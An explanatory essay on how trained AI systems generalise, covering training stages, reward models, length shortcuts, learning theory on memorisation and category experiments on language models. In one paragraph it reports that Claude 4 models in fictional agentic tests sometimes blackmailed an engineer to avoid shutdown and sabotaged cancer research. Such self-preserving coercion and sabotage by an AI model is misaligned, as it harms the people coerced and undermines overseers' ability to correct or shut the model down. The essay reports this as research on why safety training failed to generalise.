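# How trained AI systems generalise from past training signals to novel cases

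## What it means to repeat a training case or extend a principle

Generalisation is how a trained system responds to inputs that were not in its training data. The language model behind a chat assistant learns from a large but finite set of web text, example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and scores for its own answers. Users then give it questions and tasks that appear nowhere in that material. Its response may follow from the principle its developers were trying to teach, or from something else that fits the same material, and a single good answer seldom shows which.

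Collecting more examples reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concede in *Teaching Claude Why* that their employer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might act badly. The problem is also logical, because a finite set of examples fits many rules. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) note in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that decisions on unseen cases are "always underdetermined by data". Which rule a system follows depends on its inductive biases, the leanings it brings to the examples.

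### The stages of training

A training signal is anything that indicates to a system in training which outputs its developers want. Developers provide these signals at several stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The only training signal at this stage is the text itself, and whatever token came next counts as the right output. A model learns many things this way, including expectations about how a conversation or a story usually continues. These expectations, called its pretraining prior, can resurface long after pretraining ends.

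The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce example answers. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the examples covered 2,152,112 prompts, including maths problems, coding tasks, safety questions and ordinary conversation.

After fine-tuning, developers train the model on preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to these methods, explains that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given answer, while preference methods train it on which answer is better. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a judgement, by a person or another model, of which is better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes that this approach is appealing because a rater who could not write the ideal answer can often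 still say which of two is safer or more helpful. Olmo 3's chat version used 259,922 prompts at this stage, about an eighth as many as in fine-tuning.

Many developers use the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For this stage, Ettinger and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the answering model directly from the pairs. Zhao derives that method from the same probability formula that reward models use, so any gap in the pairs is a problem for both methods.

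The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check may compare the answer to a sum with the known result or run a piece of code.

Commercial models are trained in the same broad order. Anthropic (2026) describes in its public notes how Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and varied datasets, then given substantial further training aimed at behaviour that fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic has therefore put its intended principles in writing, but the model still trains on a finite collection of texts, examples and scores.

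### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 1 / 1.22 ≈ 0.82. Equal scores would give 0.5.

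Training compares the formula's predictions with the recorded judgements. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.20, and the model's weights barely change. If the rater chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.18, the penalty is about 1.70, and the correction is much larger. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical modern reward model. Its builders took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that turns its internal state into one number, and trained it in a single pass over a set of human preference pairs. They treat the score as a proxy for quality.

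Such a score has no absolute level. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 0.82, because only the difference enters the formula. The score also leaves out the reason for the judgement. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where the preferred answer is more cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The judgement records only which answer won, not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. A reward model has to infer all of that from many such pairs, and its inference is a guess for kinds of pair it has not seen.

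Reinforcement learning then magnifies the guess. Developers usually train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour, with a coefficient β that sets the size of the penalty. Zhao proves that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. A score gap of 1.5 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4.5 when β is 1, and by about 20 when β is 0.5. As the model changes, it also writes answers unlike those in the comparison data, so the reward model scores cases that are new to it as well.

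### Two rules that fit the same pairs

In a hypothetical set of preference pairs, the better answer is always correct and long, and the worse answer is always wrong and short. The trainers meant to teach correctness. Here are three reward models that training on these pairs could produce, each of which adds up points for the features of an answer.

| How the model scores an answer | Training pairs: probability that the long correct answer wins | New pair: probability that a short correct answer beats a long wrong one |
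|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points for being correct | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 points for being long | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 points for each | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The three rules make the same predictions on the training pairs and incur the same penalty, so nothing in training pushes the model towards one over another. Ten million more pairs of the same kind would not change this. Only a pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would distinguish the rules, and this training set has none.

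Real data show a weaker form of the same pattern. For part of the Olmo 3 preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one, assuming the large model's would usually be better. Large models also write more, and in a fifth of these pairs the chosen answer was longer by at least 564 tokens. For other pairs a language model acted as judge, and such judges also tend to favour longer answers. The team observed that models trained on data like this often learn to write longer answers as well as better ones, so for conversational prompts it kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

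That repair depended on someone having noticed length. Developers can filter only for coincidences they know about, so any that nobody has thought of stay in the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that their reward models relied too heavily on length when judging unseen pairs.

### Four ways of meeting a new case

The imaginary training set might include a prompt asking why the Moon has phases. The better answer explains in five sentences that sunlight always falls on half of the Moon and that an observer on Earth sees a changing share of the lit half. The worse answer gives only the Earth's shadow as the cause. After training, the reward model compares two answers to a different question, why summers are warm. One answer is that the Earth's axis is tilted. The other is a long, fluent paragraph that wrongly claims the Earth is closer to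 the Sun in summer.

A reward model might only have memorised its training data. It would then get the Moon pair right only because it was trained on that pair, and would have no basis for scoring answers about summers, which its training data did not cover.

The model might instead treat each new answer like the training answers it most resembles across all its features. The long paragraph resembles the earlier winners in length, tone and layout, while the short answer resembles them only in being right. A model that counts every resemblance equally will probably pick the paragraph, though a different weighting could change the result. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalisation. Its opposite, rule-based generalisation, uses only the few decisive features. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, based on how many features a learner uses, so a real system can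 fall anywhere between them.

The model may instead have picked up a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but is not the one its trainers intended. For example, a model that has learned "the longer answer is better" would choose the wrong answer about summers.

Finally, the model may apply the intended principle. It prefers the correct answer, short as it is.

The shortcut deserves the most care because it is as general as the principle, so showing that a system generalises does not show that it learned the right thing. A preference for longer answers learned in astronomy carries over to law, cookery and chess without any examples from those subjects. If the reward model still picks the better answer nine times in ten on subjects far from its training data, that is good evidence against memorisation. But it is no evidence against the shortcut if the better answer was also the longer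 one nine times in ten. The usual practice of holding back some of the data for testing has this weakness, because pairs from the same source contain the same coincidences.

Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish which feature a learner picks up most easily, here length or correctness, from how many features it uses to decide. A learner can be thoroughly rule-based and still have the wrong rule. They also point out that a rule applied everywhere can over-generalise when the world contains many rare exceptions, in which case a learner that relies on similarity to known cases may do better.

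### Three senses of "new"

Claims that a model handles new cases are hard to weigh until it is clear what was new about them.

A test case differs least from a training case when only the wording is new. For example, someone asks what makes the Moon wax and wane, and both candidate answers reword the originals. A model can pass this test by recognising the original pair. Training sets for language models are so large that they may well contain a reworded copy of a test item, so a correct response even to an apparently new question is doubtful evidence that the model has extended a principle.

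A stronger kind of novelty is a new combination of familiar features. The reward model was trained on short answers and on correct ones, but never on an answer that was both. Such a combination exposes the length rule, even if the test pair looks ordinary. A more exotic test can reveal less. Dasgupta and colleagues compare new combinations with cases where one feature takes a value absent from training. Here, that could be an answer written in a new language. The unfamiliar value matches none of the training cases, so it doesn't favour either verdict. A learner that judges by overall resemblance then relies on the familiar features and reaches the same verdict as one that follows the rule. The two can disagree when familiar features appear in a new combination.

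The strongest form of novelty is a new kind of situation, called an out-of-distribution case. Suppose the model that learned from explanations of the Moon now controls an email account and must decide whether to send a message. Length hardly applies to that decision. Even the intended principle needs extending, because what counts as "correct" is much less clear for actions than for statements about astronomy.

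Anthropic encountered this problem with its Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues report that, at the time, nearly all of the training meant to make the models harmless consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that could act. In fictional test scenarios that gave the model tools and a goal, it sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team's explanation is that the safety training did not generalise to these scenarios, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories often do. In support of this explanation, they found that in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

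## What learning theory says about memorising and generalising

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on training examples carries over to other cases. Many rules fit the same examples, so a learner with no inductive bias, meaning no preference among those rules, could only guess about new cases. Dasgupta and colleagues credit this point to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who made it in 1980.

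The simplest inductive bias is a fixed list of candidate rules. Suppose the list has a million rules, one of them is right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of cases has less than a 0.95 chance of getting a random example right, and less than a 0.95^m chance of getting m of them right in a row. So the chance that any such rule on the list survives m examples is below 1,000,000 × 0.95^m. With 369 examples, that is less than 1%. In general, for a list of H rules, an error rate ε and a failure probability δ, a learner needs at most

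ln(H/δ) / ε

examples, rounded up. Theorists call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Here the learner is "probably" (99%) "approximately" (95%) correct. A list a thousand times longer would need only about 138 more examples.

### When the new cases come from a different source

A PAC guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) illustrate why this assumption matters in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel happens always to be red. One rule that fits these photographs gives the correct answer whatever the pixel's colour, while another gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is not. The second rule gets every animal wrong in photographs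 with a yellow pixel. PAC theory does not rule out a network learning the second rule, although nobody expects a real network to do so.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about generalising from past cases to new ones. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue". Choosing the simpler description doesn't solve the puzzle, because what counts as simple depends on the features a learner starts with. Goodman pointed out that to people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would be the more complicated idea.

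Aaronson and colleagues take the features as given and assume a preference for sparse rules, which use only a few of them. In their theorem, each case has n features, the true rule uses at most k of them, and the learner picks a rule that also uses at most k and fits every training example. The number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where d measures how flexible the rules are once the k features are fixed. With that many examples, the chosen rule will very probably be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This holds even if the new cases come from a different source and everything else about them changes, as long as the features used by either rule, taken together, follow the same distribution as in training.

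For the reward model that learned to prefer long answers, the guarantee doesn't cover short correct answers, because the training data contained none. Sparsity doesn't favour the correctness rule over the length rule either, because each uses a single feature. A preference for sparse rules disfavours strange combinations like the one with the red pixel, but an ordinary shortcut can be as sparse as the intended principle. The theorem also doesn't predict which of two equally sparse rules a network will learn. That depends on the network's design, its training procedure and what it learned in pretraining, and finding out takes experiments.

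### Why a good learner may have to memorise

According to classical theory, a model that fits every odd example in its training data may miss the pattern. Yet image and text classifiers typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, while often scoring only 50 to 80% on test data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation.

His argument begins with how real data is distributed. Photographs of birds, for instance, are a mixture of many kinds, with different species, angles and backgrounds. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail, so a training set will contain many kinds exactly once. If the rest of the data gives no clue to the right label for such a kind, the learner can either fit the single example and give later cases of that kind the same label, or leave the example unfitted and guess.

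Whether fitting an example improves accuracy on new cases depends on how rare its kind is. Feldman calls a kind "atypical" if it makes up about one case in n, which is often enough for knowing its label to help. An "outlier" kind is so much rarer that knowing its label makes almost no difference. A learner can't tell from a single example which of the two it has seen, so to benefit from the atypical examples it has to fit the outliers too.

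Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. A learner has 1,000 training examples, each with one of two labels. Common kinds make up 80% of all cases, and the learner labels all of those correctly. Atypical kinds make up 10% of cases, and outlier kinds make up the other 10%.

| Invented example | Atypical kinds | Outlier kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
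| Kinds that appear exactly once in training | about 37 | about 100 |
| Error added by guessing on those kinds | 1.84 percentage points | 0.005 percentage points |

A learner that fits all 137 or so single examples will be wrong on about 6.8% of new cases, all from kinds that never appeared in training. One that guesses on the single examples will be wrong on about 8.7%. Nearly three quarters of the single examples were outliers, and fitting them didn't help on new cases, but the learner had no way to distinguish them from the examples worth fitting.

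Feldman's theorem makes this general. For kinds that appear once, it states that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

The quantity τ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, then τ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)], where E denotes an average over kinds. In the invented example, τ is about 0.00027. Guessing gets about 68 of the 137 single examples wrong, and 68 × 0.00027 gives the same 1.84 percentage points.

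Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With two possible labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples has an error rate 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%.

### What memorising buys, and on what conditions

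Feldman also defines memorisation precisely, as the probability that a model gets a training example right minus the probability that it would have done so had that example been left out of training. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, the score is 0.65, and Feldman would count the label as memorised. The average score over a training set essentially equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so a model that scores 100% in training and 75% in testing has an average memorisation score of about 0.25. Researchers have since applied the same idea of memorisation to reward models, by retraining them without particular judgements.

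By this definition, memorising can improve generalisation. The learner in the invented example does better on new cases because it memorises 137 labels. This depends on an assumption Feldman calls coupling, which is that a model's prediction for one example carries over to other cases of the same kind. A lookup table, which only stores each example, would gain almost nothing from memorising. A nearest-neighbour method uses the memorised labels to generalise by similarity. It gives each new case the label of the closest training case, and it gains a lot when the kinds form tight clusters.

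The theorem also requires that the label of a rare kind be hard to predict from the rest of the data, which limits what it implies for trained AI systems. If a principle covers the rare kind, a learner that has found the principle can get the label right without memorising anything. For example, a reward model that could reliably recognise a correct explanation would not need a training pair on every obscure subject. So the theorem shows that a system must memorise the rare kinds that none of its rules cover, but not that it must memorise whenever its data have a long tail.

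The tail must also contain enough kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If all the rare kinds in the invented example were one-in-a-million outliers, guessing on the single examples would lower accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. A label must also be more likely to be right than any alternative. When it is, fitting even a wrong label can be the best policy, because nothing else in the data shows that it is wrong. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the other examples reveal the mistake, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

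Experiments give the theory reasonable support. Feldman reports that, in follow-up work with Chiyuan Zhang on standard image datasets, removing memorised examples from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. Many of these examples resembled a test image that the model tended to get wrong without them. Privacy research also supports the theory. Differentially private training limits the effect that any one example can have on a model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, models trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models without the restriction. Feldman expects better techniques to close part of that gap but argues that some of it is unavoidable.

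*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts research on language as further support, but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by suggesting that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle cases that resemble none of them individually.

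### Generalising from some requirements to others

All these results are about whether low error on some cases means low error on others, but they don't cover whether that error measures what the developers care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to bring this question into the theory with a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning.

The main example is a self-driving car. The goal is safe and comfortable driving, which nobody knows how to write as a formula, so developers might train the car to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts human driving on open roads slightly better than model B, but handles rare hazards much worse. Because hazards barely affect the average score, A can score better than B while being far more dangerous.

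Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single measure with a large collection of requirements, which they call proxies. Each proxy has three parts: a loss function that measures failure, a distribution of situations to measure it in, and a threshold for the highest acceptable average loss. One proxy might cover imitation in ordinary traffic and another collisions in hazardous situations. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model fails a proxy drawn at random from the whole population. Reducing a loss further once it meets the threshold earns no credit, so smoother driving on open roads can't make up for model A's collisions.

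Training uses only some of the proxies, or requirements, and a model that meets those may or may not meet the rest. Ordinary PAC theory covers how many examples a learner needs, and Aligned-PAC also covers how many different proxies it needs, which is called proxy complexity.

For checking a finished model, the paper has a definite answer. The developers draw fresh proxies at random, test the model on fresh examples from each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. Let γ be the margin by which a failure must exceed the threshold to count as serious, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem covers a model that seriously fails more than a fraction ε of all proxies. Such a model will pass the whole test with probability at most δ if the developers use

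- at least 2 ln(1/δ)/ε proxies, and
- at least ln 2/(2γ²) examples for each.

With ε and δ both at 0.05 and γ at 0.1, the test needs 120 proxies with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model. But the draws must be independent, and the model must be fixed before the test begins. If the developers use the results to improve the model, they need a new set of proxies or an analysis that allows for the reuse. The test can also reject a good model, since one that only just meets a threshold may fail by chance.

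It is harder to say how many proxies a learner must train on, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the question open in general. They note that simple bounds exist when the number of possible models is finite and the loss on each proxy is known exactly. In that case, the formula for a list of rules applies, with proxies in place of examples. But the number it gives is too large to be useful for models of realistic size. For a network with 72 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the size of the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model, the formula requires about 16 trillion proxies to bring the failure rate down to 5%. Large networks often generalise much better than such bounds suggest, and no theory yet explains this well enough to give a practical number.

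The paper includes a training method that repeatedly retrains the model with more weight on the proxies it is failing. If the optimiser is good enough and some model can meet every requirement by some margin, the resulting mixture of models will very probably meet all the training proxies. This guarantee does not cover proxies outside the training set. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) also gives a partial result, in this case for preference data. It identifies exactly which classes of reward allow a finite number of preference judgements to improve on a starting model, but leaves open the smallest number needed.

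Even with a complete theory of proxy complexity, every guarantee in the framework would hold only for the population of proxies from which the developers draw. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that a population with many near-duplicates could leave out important requirements. They suggest that an AI agent could write proxies, but it might share blind spots with the model under test. For example, developers might write one proxy for each of a thousand school subjects, each requiring a reward model to pick the better of two answers. If the better answer is also the longer one in every subject, a model that only measures length will pass all 120 randomly drawn proxies and earn a mathematically valid certificate.

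## Category experiments that separate rules from similarity

Learning theory doesn't settle whether a trained network follows a rule, or which one. Psychologists have long faced the same question about people, and they developed category experiments to study it. A learner sees a few labelled objects and then labels a new one whose label the examples don't determine. The choice is evidence of how the learner generalises. Dasgupta and colleagues adapted this method to test machine-learning systems.

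### Three ways to prepare for a green circle

The objects in the test differ in colour and shape. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner sees no green circles in training and is then asked to label one. Only the training set changes between conditions.

| Condition | Training objects | Label from the colour rule | Label from overall similarity |
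|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax, but a shape rule fits too and gives fep | tie |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | tie |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the training labels equally well, so the learner's answer shows which feature it prefers. People usually go by shape and would call the green circle a fep. Preference data have the same structure when every better answer is both correct and long. The condition can't show how many features a learner uses, because a learner using a rule and a learner using similarity could each give either answer.

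In the zero-shot condition, the circle is a new shape, so both kinds of learner go by colour. This condition is a useful baseline because it shows whether the learner has picked up colour and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

Partial exposure adds a purple circle, labelled a fep, to the zero-shot set. A rule-user has now seen feps of both shapes, which rules out shape as the deciding feature. The new example also fits the colour rule, so a rule-user still calls the green circle a dax. A similarity-user that counts every resemblance equally should do worse than it did zero-shot, because the green circle now shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, and the labels tie.

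The equivalent for the preference data would be to add long wrong answers to the rejected ones. These would refute the length rule, but a reward model that scored answers by overall resemblance would still not clearly favour or reject a short correct answer.

### Two measures

Dasgupta and colleagues define two scores, both based on how often a learner labels the held-out combination by the intended feature, here colour:

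feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, when the learner always uses the distracting feature, to 0.5, when it always uses the intended one. A propensity of 0 indicates that the learner uses a rule, and higher values indicate more reliance on similarity. Four invented learners illustrate the propensity score.

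| Invented learner | Zero-shot accuracy | Partial-exposure accuracy | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the colour rule | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Partly relies on similarity | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Judges by overall similarity | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Never learned colour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last learner scores 0 without having any rule, so a low propensity means little unless zero-shot accuracy is high. Dasgupta and colleagues, in their experiments on text and photographs, left out networks that did poorly even on held-out data from their own training condition.

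### Where the models fell

The team first ran the test on points in a plane, where one coordinate decided the label and the other was a distractor. A linear model, which can only separate the labels with a straight line, had a propensity of 0. A Gaussian process, which in this set-up bases its predictions on nearby training points, had a high propensity, and shortening the distance over which points counted as near raised it further. When the team gave the linear model the product of the two coordinates as an extra feature, its propensity rose above 0, and a penalty that favours using few features brought it back down. The scores therefore matched what was already known about how these models generalise.

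Neural networks fell between the linear model and the Gaussian process. Wider networks relied more on similarity than one with two hidden units, but past a certain size, extra width made no difference.

In a more realistic test, a small recurrent network classified film reviews as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained the word, and the network correctly classified 84% of the reviews that did. In the partial-exposure condition, "film" appeared in half of the training reviews of one sentiment and in none of the other. Accuracy on reviews of the other sentiment that contained "film" fell to 30.1%, a propensity of 0.54.

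A pure tie would have given about 50%. The network did worse because "film" is easier to learn than sentiment. In the cue-conflict condition, it classified by sentiment only 19.7% of the time. The 0.54 therefore combines reliance on similarity with a preference for the wrong feature. Results from photographs of celebrities help separate these two effects, because image networks tended to have a positive propensity across six pairs of attributes, even when neither attribute was easier to learn.

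As a result, removing some of the training data made networks more accurate on blond men, who are rare in that dataset. When the task was to tell men from women, removing all the blond women from training raised a network's accuracy on blond men from 60% to 75%. When the task was to recognise blond hair, removing the men with other hair colours raised it from 50% to 68%. A different training mix with the same overall correlation between the attributes had no such effect, so it matters which combinations are missing, and not only how strongly the two attributes are correlated.

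### Cases in the weights and cases in the prompt

A language model can learn from cases that training stores in its weights or from cases that a user puts in the prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test both ways on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, with 32 for each feature.

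When the labelled objects were training data, the networks followed the rule completely. To test learning from the prompt, the team first trained networks to use labelled examples in the prompt, with labels that changed from one prompt to the next. Using either a rule or similarity would have worked in that training. When the prompt contained the partial-exposure examples, these networks chose the two competing labels equally often, as expected if they relied on similarity.

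Pretrained language models gave a different result. The team described the objects in colour and shape words, with nonsense words as labels. Because a model might already prefer one feature, they measured how far partial exposure moved its answers towards the predictive feature, compared with a cue-conflict prompt. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Enlarging the small transformers did not make them more rule-based, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language has enough rule-like structure to teach models to generalise by rules, but that only larger models learn to do so.

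Training signals change a model's weights, so the finding of rule-based generalisation from training is more relevant here. But it comes from small networks trained on data with two cleanly separated features. The team could not repeat the test on the large models because that would have required retraining them on controlled data.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, later compared the two routes in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by either fine-tuning it on made-up facts or putting the facts in the prompt. In one test, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them. When asked to pick the name that matched a description, the model was almost always right with the sentences in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It also did better with the facts in the prompt on syllogisms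 and, by a smaller margin, on reversed comparisons between nonsense creatures. Putting the facts in the prompt barely helped when the data gave only one fact about a category, and the fine-tuned model got some reversals right when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two teams measured different things. Chan and colleagues tested which features a model uses to assign a label, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a statement it has learned to draw conclusions in another form. A model could apply a classification rule consistently and still fail to reverse a sentence from its training. Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to repair the gap. They had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then often did better than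 giving the model the data in its prompt.

### Nouns from invented adjectives

English adjectives ending in -able nearly always form nouns with -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish with -ness, as in "selfishness", while those ending in -ive and -ous vary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used this variation to test GPT-J, an older language model with public training data.

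They fitted two models from cognitive science to the adjectives and nouns in that data. One extracts rules, such as "after -tive, use -ity", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores all the words and chooses the ending whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new adjective. They then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, checked that none appeared in the training data, and compared the models' choices with GPT-J's.

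For adjectives ending in -able and -ish, the rule model and the similarity model each matched 89.3% and 99.7% of GPT-J's choices, respectively. Regular patterns like these can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answers. For -ous, the best similarity model matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule model 65.7%. For -ive, they matched 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule gives "pepulativity", but GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", apparently because of similar words such as "manipulativeness". That word occurs 1,544 times in the training data, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

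Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones for all ten endings they examined, including the most regular. A rule should treat common and rare words alike, so they concluded that GPT-J forms even its regular nouns by analogy with stored examples. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the margins on invented adjectives are small and the frequency effect concerns nouns that GPT-J had seen. A system could store common nouns and still use a rule for new ones.

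Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found more rule-like behaviour in the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. They studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each model represents a word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and they looked for a single direction in that space that separates vowel sounds from consonants. They found the direction using only words whose spelling agrees with their sound, but it also correctly classified 129 of 132 words whose spelling does not, including "hour" and "university".

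To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee invented 500 words for each model and changed only their position along it. As the position moved from consonant to vowel, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an". The models had no stored article for these words, so memorisation can't explain the result. Kim and Lee describe the behaviour as rule-like and do not claim to have found a symbolic rule, but it counts as rule-based generalisation in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense.

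### Tests on later models

Since 2025, researchers have given similar tests to chat and reasoning models, nearly always with the examples in the prompt. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test on versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025). The models generally relied on shape more than colour, and this bias was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. In the text version, they tended to rely on whichever feature the description mentioned first. The test measures only feature-level bias, but it shows that a small change in presentation can alter which rule a model appears to follow.

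Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on more complicated categories, such as objects that are blue or small but not both. The models had to work out the rule from labelled examples. Some predicted how people learn these categories at least as well as the best existing models, which build rules from logical operators such as "and" and "not".

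Another test, the number game, gives a learner a few numbers and asks whether others belong with them. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. People combined mathematical rules with numerical closeness. After seeing 10, for example, they accepted both nearby numbers and multiples of 5 or 10. When given several examples, o1-mini relied on rules, but it hardly generalised from a single example. Bazigaran and Sohn also fitted a statistical model in which 1 means complete reliance on rules, and estimated 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. The fit was considerably worse for o1-mini, so these estimates are weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-4o and two other language models were less systematic in their use of both rules and closeness.

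In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case from the same game. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all said yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers were odd. People seem to have given some weight to the examples being in the teens and thirties. The team chose this item because models and people disagreed on it sharply, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

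### Past decisions as examples

A more practical test comes from customer service, where a company may show a language model similar past cases alongside its written policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a past case's recorded decision from the effect of its facts.

They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and wrote 310 requests. They kept 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request they wrote near-copies whose facts clearly called for approval, and others whose facts clearly called for denial. The model saw three of these near-copies at a time as precedents, marked as approved, marked as denied, or with no decision.

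One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. It never approved the refund when given three weak cases marked as denied, and always approved it when the same cases were marked as approved.

The team defines the label effect as the change in approval rate when the labels switch from denied to approved. To measure the facts contrast, they removed the labels and replaced the precedents that deserved denial with ones that deserved approval. DeepSeek's approval rates illustrate both measures.

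| Labels on the precedents | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

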